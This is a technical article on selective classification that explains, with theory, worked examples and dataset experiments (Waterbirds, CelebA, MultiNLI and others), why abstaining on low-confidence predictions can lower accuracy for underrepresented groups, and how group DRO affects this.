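Goldwasser and colleagues warn against relying on PQ learning when the training set is unrepresentative. Their example is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and makes far more mistakes on dark-skinned faces, probably because its training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. Abstaining on dark-skinned faces would reduce errors, but it would also deny the service to people who were underrepresented in the data. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse data instead, even at greater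 expense, or not using machine learning at all.

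## Theory of when abstaining more lowers a group's accuracy

Raising the threshold changes each group's coverage and risk. The risk usually falls, but it rises in some groups because the model is wrong more often on the inputs in those groups where it is more confident. Jones and colleagues worked out when this happens from the distribution of confidence over a group's right and wrong predictions.

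### The signed margin

The signed margin of an input is the model's confidence in its prediction, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. A margin of 2 means a confident correct prediction, −2 means a confident mistake, and a value near 0 means the prediction is close to a guess. At threshold τ, the system answers correctly on inputs with a margin of at least τ, answers wrongly on inputs with a margin of −τ or less, and abstains on everything in between.

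Let F(x) be the fraction of inputs with a margin of at most x. Then

selective accuracy(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

The numerator is the fraction of inputs answered correctly, and the denominator is the coverage. The same formula gives the accuracy of a single group if F describes the margins in that group.

The theory requires a confidence scale that starts at zero, so Jones and colleagues convert the softmax probability p of the predicted class into ½ log(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 at p = 0.5, 1 at p = 0.88 and 2 at p = 0.98. With two classes, it equals half the difference between the two logits. Because rescaling the confidence doesn't change the risk-coverage curve, the results also hold for margins that have the required shape only after rescaling.

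### Three groups with normal margins

Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean then determines the full-coverage accuracy.

| Accuracy at full coverage | Mean margin | Coverage at τ = 1 | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 2 | Accuracy at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.25 | 33.3% | 31.6% | 5.2% | 23.1% |
| 60% | 0.25 | 33.3% | 68.4% | 5.2% | 76.9% |
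| 95% | 1.64 | 74.5% | 99.5% | 36.1% | 99.96% |

In the 60% group, 22.76% of the inputs have a margin above 1 and 10.50% have a margin below −1, so accuracy at threshold 1 is 22.76 / (22.76 + 10.50) = 68.4%. In the 40% group, 10.50% of the inputs are answered correctly at this threshold and 22.76% incorrectly, so abstaining lowers accuracy from 40% to 31.6%.

Average accuracy can rise even when one group's accuracy falls. If the 40% group and the 95% group are equally large, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases average accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5% but lowers the 40% group's accuracy to 31.6%.

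### The one-half rule

Proposition 1 of Jones and colleagues extends this pattern from normal distributions to a much wider family, the left-log-concave distributions. A distribution is left-log-concave if the logarithm of F is concave to the left of the mean. This means that if we move left from the mean in equal steps, each step passes at least as large a share of the inputs still to the left as the step before it did. Normal and uniform distributions have this property. So does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same variance, even when it has two separate humps.

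For a symmetric, left-log-concave margin distribution, selective accuracy rises with the threshold if full-coverage accuracy is at least one half, and falls otherwise. Conversely, a symmetric distribution must be left-log-concave if, however far it is shifted left or right, selective accuracy rises with the threshold whenever full-coverage accuracy is at least one half.

The proof compares the shares of remaining wrong and right answers that a small increase in the threshold τ removes. These shares are proportional to f(−τ) / F(−τ) for wrong answers and f(τ) / (1 − F(τ)) for right answers, where f is the density of the margins and F is their cumulative distribution. Accuracy rises exactly when the share of wrong answers removed is larger. In the 60% group at threshold 1, an increase of 0.01 removes about 1.7% of the wrong answers and 1.3% of the right ones. Because the distribution is symmetric,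 the right and wrong answers form two tails of the same shape. If the mean is above zero, the wrong tail starts farther from the mean, where a left-log-concave distribution loses a larger share per step. If the mean is below zero, the right tail starts farther out, so right answers disappear faster and accuracy falls.

Abstaining more can lower accuracy when the margin distribution has heavy tails, even if it is symmetric. Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom is one example. If the margins follow this distribution centered at 1, accuracy is 79% at full coverage, 84% at threshold 1, 82% at threshold 2 and 68% at threshold 5. Accuracy falls at the higher thresholds because they exclude most of the correct predictions but keep a few very confident mistakes.

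*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, gives a later condition that avoids assumptions about shape. It defines a score as rank-calibrated if the predictions in any band of confidence have an expected loss at least as high as that of the predictions above the band. Raising the threshold then cannot increase selective risk. But a score can satisfy this condition over a whole population and violate it within one group, so a guarantee for waterbirds on land requires the condition to hold within that group.

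### Skewed margins

Real margin distributions are often skewed. Jones and colleagues model this by multiplying a symmetric density by a weight that increases from left to right for a right skew, or decreases for a left skew. Proposition 2 covers the cases where the skew reinforces the existing trend. If accuracy rises with the threshold under the symmetric density, it also rises after a right skew, and if it falls, it also falls after a left skew.

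The result does not cover cases where the skew works against the trend, such as a group with accuracy above 50% but a long left tail of confident mistakes. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device are of this kind, with full-coverage accuracies above 50% and skewness of −0.30 and −0.33. Their measured accuracy rises and then falls as coverage shrinks, which neither proposition predicts.

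A hypothetical group shows how accuracy can rise and then fall as the threshold increases. Suppose the model classifies 80% of the images by the bird, with normally distributed margins of mean 1 and standard deviation 1. It classifies the other 20% by a misleading background, with normally distributed margins of mean −3 and standard deviation 0.5. Accuracy rises from 67.3% at full coverage to 68.6% at threshold 0.5, because the threshold first removes low-margin mistakes on images classified by the bird. Accuracy then drops to 64.7% at threshold 1 and 39.2% at threshold 2, because the higher thresholds remove many correct answers but few of the mistakes caused by the background.

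### The group-agnostic reference

Even when abstaining helps a weak group, it may help a strong group more. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each selective classifier with a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, the reference has the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the classifier, but each kind is drawn at random from the classifier's full-coverage predictions, regardless of group. The two therefore have the same average accuracy and coverage, and differ only in how their answers are distributed over the groups.

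If the 60% and 95% groups from the table are equal in size, the classifier at threshold 1 keeps 62.5% of its right predictions and 24.3% of its wrong ones overall. The reference keeps the same percentages within each group. In the weaker group, it therefore gives a right answer on 0.60 × 62.5% = 37.5% of the group's inputs and a wrong one on 0.40 × 24.3% = 9.7%, for an accuracy of 79.4%. The classifier's accuracy there is only 68.4%. In the stronger group, the reference has an accuracy of 98.0%, compared with 99.5% for the classifier.

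The reference serves as a modest standard of fairness. It can't be used as a classifier because it requires the correct labels. Jones and colleagues also define a more ambitious "Robin Hood" reference, which selects as many right answers from the weaker group, and as many wrong answers from the stronger one, as it needs to bring the two accuracies as close together as possible. In this example, it could raise the weaker group's accuracy to the overall average of 89.9%.

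### Why a large gap is hard to close by abstaining

Proposition 3 gives a condition that the worst group must meet to do at least as well as its reference at every threshold. It assumes that the worst group and the other inputs both have full-coverage accuracies above one half. Write f(0) for the density of margins at zero. The condition is

f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ error_others / error_worst,

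where the errors are the error rates at full coverage. The condition concerns the first small step away from full coverage. That step must remove at least as large a share of the worst group's mistakes as of everyone else's.

The two normal groups fail this test. Their densities at zero are 0.103 and 0.386, a ratio of 0.27, while their error rates are 5% and 40%, a ratio of 0.125. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.01 removes about 2% of the stronger group's mistakes and about 1% of the weaker group's, because most of the stronger group's few mistakes lie close to zero while the weaker group's extend much further into the confident range.

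A larger accuracy gap lowers the limit on the right-hand side of the condition, which makes the condition harder to satisfy. If the weaker group started at 90% accuracy instead of 60%, the density ratio would be 0.59 and the limit 0.50, so the condition would still fail. But at threshold 1 the weaker group would reach 98.2% accuracy, just below its reference's 98.5%.

Proposition 4 covers the case where the two margin distributions are log-concave and have the same shape, but one is shifted to the left. Log-concavity here requires the logarithm of the density itself to be concave over the whole range, as it is for a normal distribution. The group on the left is then no more accurate than its reference at any threshold. As the threshold rises, the group's share of all correct answers falls and its share of all incorrect answers grows. In the example with accuracies of 60% and 95%, the weaker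 group gives 39% of the correct answers and 89% of the incorrect ones at full coverage, compared with 24% and 96% at threshold 1. The reference keeps both shares at their full-coverage values. The margin distributions in CheXpert-device look roughly like shifted copies of one another, so the proposition helps explain the results on that dataset.

If the groups' margin distributions have the same shape except for their width, the worst group's margins must be less spread out than the others' for the group to match its reference. In Waterbirds they are more spread out. A smaller spread does not guarantee a match. In the normal example, the condition at zero holds once the weaker group's standard deviation is below 0.47. But with a standard deviation of 0.4 and the same 60% full-coverage accuracy, the group reaches only 81% accuracy at threshold 1, while its reference reaches 98%. Jones and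 colleagues simulated many pairs of normal distributions and found that the worst group fell short of its reference in most of them.

### The effect on a change in group proportions

Each group's margins determine how the effect of a group shift changes with the threshold. Suppose the 60% group makes up 5% of the calibration data and 50% of the test data, and the 95% group makes up the rest of each.

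| Threshold | Selective risk, calibration mix | Selective risk, test mix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 22.5% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 10.1% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14 |

Abstaining more lowers the risk in both populations, but much faster in the calibration population. A threshold certified for a strict target can therefore miss its target by a larger factor than one certified for a loose target. Abstention is still worthwhile here, since a risk of 3.0% is much better than 22.5%.

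### How a misleading cue produces confident errors

The propositions take the margins as given. Spurious correlations tend to produce unfavorable margins because the model computes its confidence from the same features as its prediction. For example, a model that relies mainly on the background is confident that any bird in a dense forest is a landbird, and unsure when the background is blurry. Among waterbirds on land, it therefore makes its most confident mistakes on those with the clearest forest backgrounds. Raising the confidence threshold discards the waterbirds with ambiguous backgrounds, which the model had the best chance of classifying correctly.

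Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, analyze this with a model that has two features. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, which stands for the bird, is y plus normal noise. The other stands for the background. It is y plus noise in the majority of the data and −y plus noise in a minority with share δ. Both kinds of noise have variance σ². A standard linear method, Fisher's discriminant, then weights the bird and the background in the ratio

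1 : (1 − 2δ)σ² / (σ² + 4δ(1 − δ)).

Whenever δ is below one half, the background gets a positive weight. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the ratio of the weights is 1 : 0.76. If confidence is the distance from the decision boundary, the signed margin is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, but its mean is 1 + 0.76 in the majority and 1 − 0.76 in the minority. This is the situation in Proposition 4.

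The resulting accuracy is 91.9% in the majority and 57.7% in the minority. Ignoring the background would give 84.1% in both groups but lower overall accuracy from 90.2% to 84.1%, so a method that optimizes average accuracy uses the background. With the threshold at one standard deviation of the margin, accuracy rises to 98.8% in the majority and 64.4% in the minority, where the group-agnostic reference is 87%.

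When the two features are equally noisy, the background never gets more weight than the bird, so the minority group's accuracy stays above 50%. But birds are probably harder to recognize than backgrounds. If the noise in the bird feature has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the same method gives the background feature three times as much weight as the bird feature. Minority accuracy is then 28.8% with no abstention and falls to 15.3% at a threshold of one standard deviation, while majority accuracy rises from 86.6% to 96.9%.

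Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues prove that the minority's points lie closer to the boundary on average than the majority's, and so get less confident predictions, because the two features pull the classifier's score in opposite directions. With equal noise, a threshold at one standard deviation gives a coverage of 33% on the minority and 66% on the majority. The system abstains more on the misleading cases, as one would want, but it loses right answers there almost as fast as wrong ones.

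A second example in the same paper removes the noise from the label, so that the first feature alone determines it. Because the two features are correlated, most training points lie along a diagonal, and the best-fitting boundary tilts toward the background feature. As a result, the classifier is confidently wrong in large regions far from the boundary. Bayesian logistic regression, which accounts for many plausible boundaries instead of one, also has such regions. This matters for active learning, which selects the inputs the classifier is least confident about for people to label, and so won't select the inputs that would correct it.

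Neural networks are not linear, but their training can have a similar effect. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how this happens in networks trained to predict the label from the input. They first use the misleading cue to fit the majority examples correctly and confidently. The loss on those examples then flattens out, leaving little training signal for the real feature, and the networks overfit the few remaining examples where the cue fails. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models often had perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did consistently poorly on new examples from them. With a strong spurious correlation, test accuracy in the worst group could be close to 0%. Standard training can therefore produce group accuracies below one half, where abstaining can hurt by Proposition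 1.

### Unequal results from equal starting points

Abstention can harm a group even without a gap at full coverage. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) study models that predict a number, such as a patient's annual medical costs, and abstain when the predicted error is large. In their toy example, the target is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The noise has variance 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂ in the majority, which makes up 90% of the data, and 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂) in the minority.

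Both groups have the same best prediction and the same mean squared error at full coverage, 0.125. But an uncertainty estimate fitted to all the data mostly reflects the majority, so it assigns low uncertainty when X₂ is small, which is where the minority's data are noisiest. Under the strictest thresholds, the majority's error approaches 0 and the minority's approaches 0.15. Estimating uncertainty from X₁ alone lets both groups' errors fall as the model abstains more, but raises the overall error slightly.

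Methods that equalize accuracy across groups at full coverage, such as group DRO, help with abstention only if they also make the margins similar across groups.

Shah and colleagues prove that abstaining more never increases any group's error if the features satisfy sufficiency and the model predicts the average target for those features, using the variance around that average as its uncertainty. Sufficiency means that a person's group provides no information about the target beyond what the features provide. A weaker version of sufficiency requires only that the target's average and variance, given the features, be the same in every group.

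The theorem is hard to apply to Waterbirds because the dataset's groups are defined partly by the label, so knowing the group reveals the label. Sufficiency then holds only if the features determine the label, in which case an ideal classifier would not need to abstain.

### Limits of the theory

The analysis of Jones and colleagues covers only accuracy among answered inputs, not the harm from abstaining or the fairness of unequal coverage. In the normal example, the 60% group's accuracy rises to 68.4% at threshold 1, but two thirds of its members get no answer, compared with a quarter of the 95% group. If an overworked doctor handles the abstentions, the longer wait may matter more to those patients than the improved accuracy.

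The analysis also does not predict the margins from the training data and the training method. Jones and colleagues leave this question open, and the two-feature model answers it only for one simple classifier. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) breaks down a selective classifier's shortfall into several causes, including label noise, a model that is too limited and a confidence score that ranks the inputs badly. This can help a developer see why abstention works poorly overall. The paper cites Jones and colleagues on the risk of unequal abstention across groups, but its breakdown does not measure this inequality.

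The propositions also describe exact distributions rather than finite samples. If the 60% group had 642 images, like the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set, the system would answer about 34 of them at threshold 2. The standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 7 percentage points, so a group's measured curve can rise or fall by chance where the system answers few images.

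## Experiments on five datasets with spurious correlations

Jones and colleagues trained ordinary neural network classifiers on Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert-device, CivilComments and MultiNLI, then measured each group's accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold below which the classifiers abstained. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. Worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA, went up and down on Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, and rose slowly on MultiNLI.

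### Networks, training and confidence scores

Jones and colleagues used ResNet50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, DenseNet121 for the chest X-rays, and the language model BERT for the two text datasets. They trained all the networks with standard empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over the training set. They used group labels only to calculate accuracy and coverage within each group afterwards, not in training or in the abstention rule.

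The Waterbirds and CelebA experiments reused the settings of Sagawa and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained networks for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. Their networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, but test accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. BERT behaved similarly on MultiNLI, with 65.7% test accuracy in the worst group. A developer therefore can't tell from training accuracy that a network will do badly on a group in the test data, and has almost no training mistakes from which to choose a threshold.

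The main confidence score was softmax response. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with Monte Carlo dropout and got similar results. They report on the Stanford AI Lab blog that both scores were disproportionately overconfident on wrong predictions in the worst groups.

The experiments use only two scores, but on four of the five datasets, which have two classes, the results for softmax response also apply to several other scores. If one class has probability p, the other has 1 − p, so softmax response, the logit gap and the entropy of the probabilities all depend only on how far p is from one half. They therefore rank the inputs identically and produce the same curve in every group. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant to make the probabilities more realistic, doesn't change the ranking. A score can produce a different curve from the same two-class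 network only if it uses something other than p. Monte Carlo dropout does this, and so does the maximum logit, which is the top class score without the other one subtracted.

### How to read the averages on Waterbirds

Jones and colleagues plot each group's accuracy and coverage against average coverage. On Waterbirds, with the groups weighted by their training shares, this is

average coverage = 0.730 × (landbirds on land) + 0.038 × (landbirds on water) + 0.012 × (waterbirds on land) + 0.220 × (waterbirds on water),

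where each bracket stands for the coverage of that group. If the network stopped answering waterbirds on land altogether, average coverage would drop by at most 1.2 percentage points. An average coverage of 50% could therefore mean that the network answers nearly all of the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, or hardly any.

The weights affect average accuracy in the same way. Waterbirds on land contributed about 0.5 points of the 2.7% average error in the networks of Sagawa and colleagues. This group makes up 11.1% of the images in the actual test set, and weighting it by that proportion would raise its contribution to 4.4 points. The average curve therefore can't show what happens to selective risk after a group shift.

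CelebA needs no reweighting, but the rare group has little effect on its average either. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives the training shares as 44% non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men.

### Accuracy in the worst groups

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy in the worst group as the model abstains more |
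|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet50 | Falls |
| Waterbirds | ResNet50 | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| CheXpert-device | DenseNet121 | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| CivilComments | BERT | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| MultiNLI | BERT | Rises, but more slowly than in other groups |

The CelebA result most weakens the usual case for abstention. In the worst group, blond men, the network was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. Raising the threshold to be safe would therefore lower the overall error rate but raise it for blond men. If accuracy for that group starts at 41.1%, as in the networks of Sagawa and colleagues, more than 58.9% of the answers the network still gave about blond men would be wrong.

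On the three datasets with mixed results, abstaining sometimes raised the worst group's accuracy, but by no more than 10 percentage points except at coverage so low that the estimates were noisy. In CheXpert-device, accuracy did not improve much for patients who had fluid around the lung but no chest drain yet.

On MultiNLI, reducing average coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group. The worst group's error rate therefore went from about 1.5 times that of the second-worst group to five times. The worst group reached 80% accuracy only at very low coverage.

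At the half-coverage threshold, a population made up of only these two MultiNLI groups would have a selective risk between 5% and 25%, depending on how many of the answered inputs came from each. Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of changing these proportions. They varied the threshold on the test set without first choosing one on separate calibration data, so their results describe the groups' behavior at every threshold but do not test any particular guarantee about error.

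### Comparison with the group-agnostic reference

Average accuracy rises on every dataset, so the worst group could just be part of a general improvement, even if its accuracy changes at a different rate. The group-agnostic reference helps to check this. The fraction of right answers it keeps is the same in every group, and so is the fraction of wrong answers, so the ratio of right to wrong answers grows by the same factor in every group. The MultiNLI results are far from this pattern.

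| MultiNLI group | Right answers per wrong answer, full coverage | Right answers per wrong answer, half coverage | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Second worst | 3.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 |

Had the worst group's ratio also grown by a factor of 5.7, its accuracy at half coverage would have been 91% instead of 75%.

On CelebA, the reference's accuracy rises in every group whenever average accuracy rises, but the classifier's accuracy on blond men falls.

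In a rough illustration using Sagawa and colleagues' numbers for Waterbirds, a network starts at 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Its reference reaches 70% in the worst group when average accuracy has risen only to 98.2%. The real classifiers gained no more than 10 points in worst-group accuracy outside the noisy range, however far the average rose. Jones and colleagues found that softmax response did substantially worse than the reference for the worst groups, and Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

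### The Robin Hood reference

The Robin Hood reference represents the hope that abstention would favor the group with the most mistakes. It distributes the classifier's total right and wrong answers among the groups to make their accuracies as close as possible.

The two normal groups from earlier, with full-coverage accuracies of 60% and 95%, now have 1,000 images each. At threshold 1, the classifier gives 968 right answers and 109 wrong ones. The three systems distribute them as follows.

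| System | Weaker group: right | Weaker group: wrong | Weaker group: accuracy | Stronger group: right | Stronger group: wrong | Stronger group: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 228 | 105 | 68.4% | 740 | 4 | 99.5% |
| Group-agnostic reference | 375 | 97 | 79.4% | 593 | 12 | 98.0% |
| Robin Hood reference | 524 | 59 | 89.9% | 444 | 50 | 89.9% |

The Robin Hood reference equalizes the groups' accuracies by keeping all 50 of the stronger group's mistakes and discarding more than half of its right answers. It marks the upper end of a scale and isn't a sensible way to run a system, since it deliberately answers wrongly where the classifier would have abstained. If abstention favored the worst group, that group's accuracy would lie between the two references, but in the experiments it usually lay below both.

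Near full coverage, even the Robin Hood reference can do little, because it has to keep nearly all the answers. Removing a group's errors rarely requires many abstentions, though. In a Waterbirds network that gets 40% of waterbirds on land wrong, abstaining on exactly those mistakes would make every remaining answer in the group correct and lower average coverage by only about 0.5 percentage points. Softmax response can't do this because it gives many of these mistakes high confidence.

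### Which results the theory explains

The one-half rule predicts the direction of the curve on two datasets. Standard training leaves the worst group below 50% accuracy on CelebA, where abstaining hurts it, and above 50% on MultiNLI, where abstaining helps.

The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device also start above 50% accuracy, but the rule doesn't apply to them because their margins are left-skewed. On CivilComments, the accuracy curve changes direction, so the margin distribution can't be symmetric and left-log-concave, as the rule requires, unless the reversals are due to chance.

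A developer who knew only the full-coverage accuracies would therefore have predicted the right direction for CelebA and MultiNLI, but would have been too optimistic about Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. They could have anticipated the problem from the skewness, but measuring it takes labeled examples from the group. With those examples they could plot the accuracy curve directly, so the theory is more useful for explaining the curves than for replacing the measurement.

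### Noise in the small groups

For the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set, an accuracy of 41.1% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 34% to 48%, which supports the claim that this group's accuracy starts below 50%. But if the network classifies only 45 of them, the standard error doubles to about 7 points, and the exact shape of the curve becomes hard to trust.

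An accuracy of 60% on the 642 waterbirds on land has a standard error of 1.9 points. At the same accuracy, the standard error rises to 7 points if the model answers only 50 of them, and to 10 points if it answers 25, which is as large as the biggest gain that Jones and colleagues saw outside the noisy range. MultiNLI's smallest group is larger, with roughly 900 test examples, because Sagawa and colleagues shuffled the dataset into new splits and put 30% into the test set.

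A smooth curve can still reflect noise. Neighboring points share most of their images, so a few confident mistakes that happen to be in the test set can bend a long stretch of the curve. The small rises and dips on Waterbirds therefore deserve less weight than the overall result, which is that the worst group gained much less than the average improvement would suggest.

A different random start or a slightly different training schedule can also change which birds a network gets wrong, and a standard error calculated from the test images doesn't include this variation.

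### What Waterbirds can show about abstention

Whether the worst group's accuracy is above or below one half depends heavily on training time and regularization strength. Sagawa and colleagues tried three recipes for standard training.

| Recipe | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
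| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds changes by less than 4 points between recipes, but worst-group accuracy changes by more than 50 points. The mixed curve of Jones and colleagues comes from the first recipe. With either of the others, worst-group accuracy would start far below 50%, and abstaining more would lower it further unless the margins had an unusual shape. The finding that abstention has mixed effects on Waterbirds therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the dataset.

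The strength of the cue also matters. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares the usual version of Waterbirds with one in which every training background matches the bird. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was 64.9% on the usual version and 46.4% on the fully matched one. The paper reports a spread of 6.9 points for the second figure. If that reflects differences between training runs, one run could start above 50% and another below it. The paper measures accuracy without abstention, so whether the curves change direction remains untested.

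Label errors are a greater problem for abstention than for ordinary accuracy. If 3% of the waterbirds on land were mislabeled, a network that recognized every bird with complete confidence would still show a selective risk of 3% in this group. No threshold would remove it, because the supposed mistakes would be among the network's most confident answers. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Anyone who uses the original to study very low error rates should check whether the confident mistakes are real.

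The same paper changes the mix of species within the minority group between training and testing. Most of the methods it compares then lose a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The official Waterbirds splits don't include such a change, so testing on them can't show whether a threshold would still work after one.

Waterbirds also has only one misleading cue, an artificial pairing of each kind of bird with one typical background. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) contrasts this one-to-one pattern with Spawrious, an image dataset where several classes can go with several backgrounds, and with UrbanCars, which has more than one misleading cue. If one cue points to the right class and another to the wrong one, the network's confidence may drop, and a threshold might then work better than it does on Waterbirds, though it could work worse if both cues point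 to the wrong class. Results on Waterbirds don't show which case is more common in practice.

The other four datasets partly make up for this. Their cues were already in the data, and the same general result appears in faces, X-rays and text, so pasting birds into forest scenes is unlikely to explain all five results.

### Later work with these datasets

*Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (2021) quickly followed up on this finding, proposing a sufficiency criterion for classifiers to remedy the problem.

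As of late 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated all five experiments with newer networks. The closest extension is by Sahoo and colleagues, who apply the group-agnostic reference to Waterbirds and to NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied contexts. They also compare the logit gap with the maximum logit. Because they use frozen vision-language models, their results can't show whether a newer network would repeat the 2020 patterns after the same standard training.

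Most recent work on these datasets tries to raise the worst group's accuracy at full coverage, and much of it still uses older networks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) trains ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also uses ResNet-50 for its photographs. The age of Jones and colleagues' networks is therefore less of a problem for comparing results within this literature than for predicting how current systems behave. But worst-group accuracy at full coverage is only one point on the accuracy-coverage curve. Two networks that both reach 85% at that point can differ greatly in how confident they are on the 15% they get wrong, so papers that report only that point don't show how a confidence threshold would affect accuracy.

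*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which discusses abstention as a way to reduce discrimination by AI systems, repeats the warning that abstention can widen gaps between groups, and attributes this to higher uncertainty in underrepresented groups. That would explain why these groups get fewer answers, but not, by itself, why accuracy fell on CelebA. If the network's confidence were simply low for blond men, a higher threshold would remove wrong predictions along with right ones. Accuracy fell because the wrong predictions were more confident than the right ones.

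## Experiments that change how the model or the rejection rule is trained

Abstention works badly on the worst groups because standard training leaves the network with many confident mistakes on them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the training objective, the features or the rejection rule. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, has the most support. Jones and colleagues found that abstention raised the worst-group accuracy of group DRO models on all five of their datasets. But Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found that the error rate of a group DRO model for toxic comments rose as it abstained more. Differences in the groups and the training could explain much of this conflict.

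### How group DRO works

The worst possible mix of groups consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so group DRO minimizes

max over groups g of (average training loss in g).

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues alternates between updating the network and updating a set of group weights:

1. Give each group a weight, so that the weights sum to one.
2. Draw training examples and calculate the loss in their groups.
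3. Multiply the weight of each of those groups by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, then rescale the weights so that they again sum to one.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, multiplying each example's contribution by its group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2. With η = 0.01, the second group's weight grows from 50% to 73% after 100 updates of each group. Training then focuses on that group until its loss falls.

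Group DRO fails if the network can fit every training example, because all the group losses then approach zero and the group weights no longer matter. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. The table shows worst-group test accuracy after training with group DRO.

| Recipe | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
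| Strong penalty on large weights | 84.6% | 86.7% | not reported |
| Early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Even with a strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

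Drawing training examples equally often from every group is simpler than group DRO and came close to it on the two image datasets. On Waterbirds, it reached 88.0% and group DRO reached 91.4% when both were tuned. On MultiNLI, it reached only 64.8%, less than standard training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

### Abstention on group DRO models

Jones and colleagues retrained their five networks with group DRO and applied softmax response as before. As coverage fell, worst-group accuracy now rose on every dataset, including CelebA, where it had dropped after standard training. It rose about as fast as in the group-agnostic reference, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

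Jones and colleagues attribute this to the worst group's margins, which came to resemble the average margins even though group DRO doesn't directly optimize for that.

Results on MultiNLI and CivilComments departed from the general pattern. On MultiNLI, accuracy dropped in two groups at about 20% average coverage. At that point the network answered fewer than 1% of the inputs in those groups, and Jones and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 most confident examples had the wrong label. On CivilComments, accuracy improved only slowly in two groups, but it followed the general pattern once they removed comments that only 50–60% of annotators had called toxic. Problems with the labels therefore probably caused some of the apparent failures of abstention.

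These results matter for group shift because no mix of the same groups can have a higher error rate than the worst group. After standard training to convergence on Waterbirds, the error rate at full coverage is 2.7% in the training mix and 40.0% if every bird is a waterbird on land, a ratio of 15. For group DRO with the size correction, the rates are 6.3% and 9.5%, a ratio of 1.5. Group DRO therefore lowers the error rate under this shift but more than doubles it in the training mix. If abstention follows the group-agnostic reference, the odds of error shrink by the same factor in every group, so the ratio should stay near 1.5 instead of growing with the threshold.

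### A toxicity study with the opposite result

Surana trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognize toxic comments. He compared standard training, group DRO and a reweighted version that gives comments from rare groups more weight, up to 50. Each group consists of the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one identity, such as Muslim or female. Comments that mention no identity form the background.

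| Measure | Standard | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment scores above non-toxic one (AUC) | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| The same, toxic background against non-toxic "white" comment | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| Calibration error | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Overall error rate as the model abstains more | falls from 5.35% to 0.75% at 70% coverage | falls less steeply | rises |

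The first two rows give the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, calculated in 15 bins. Both alternatives to standard training were better at ranking non-toxic comments about white people below toxic comments, but their probabilities matched the observed frequencies less closely.

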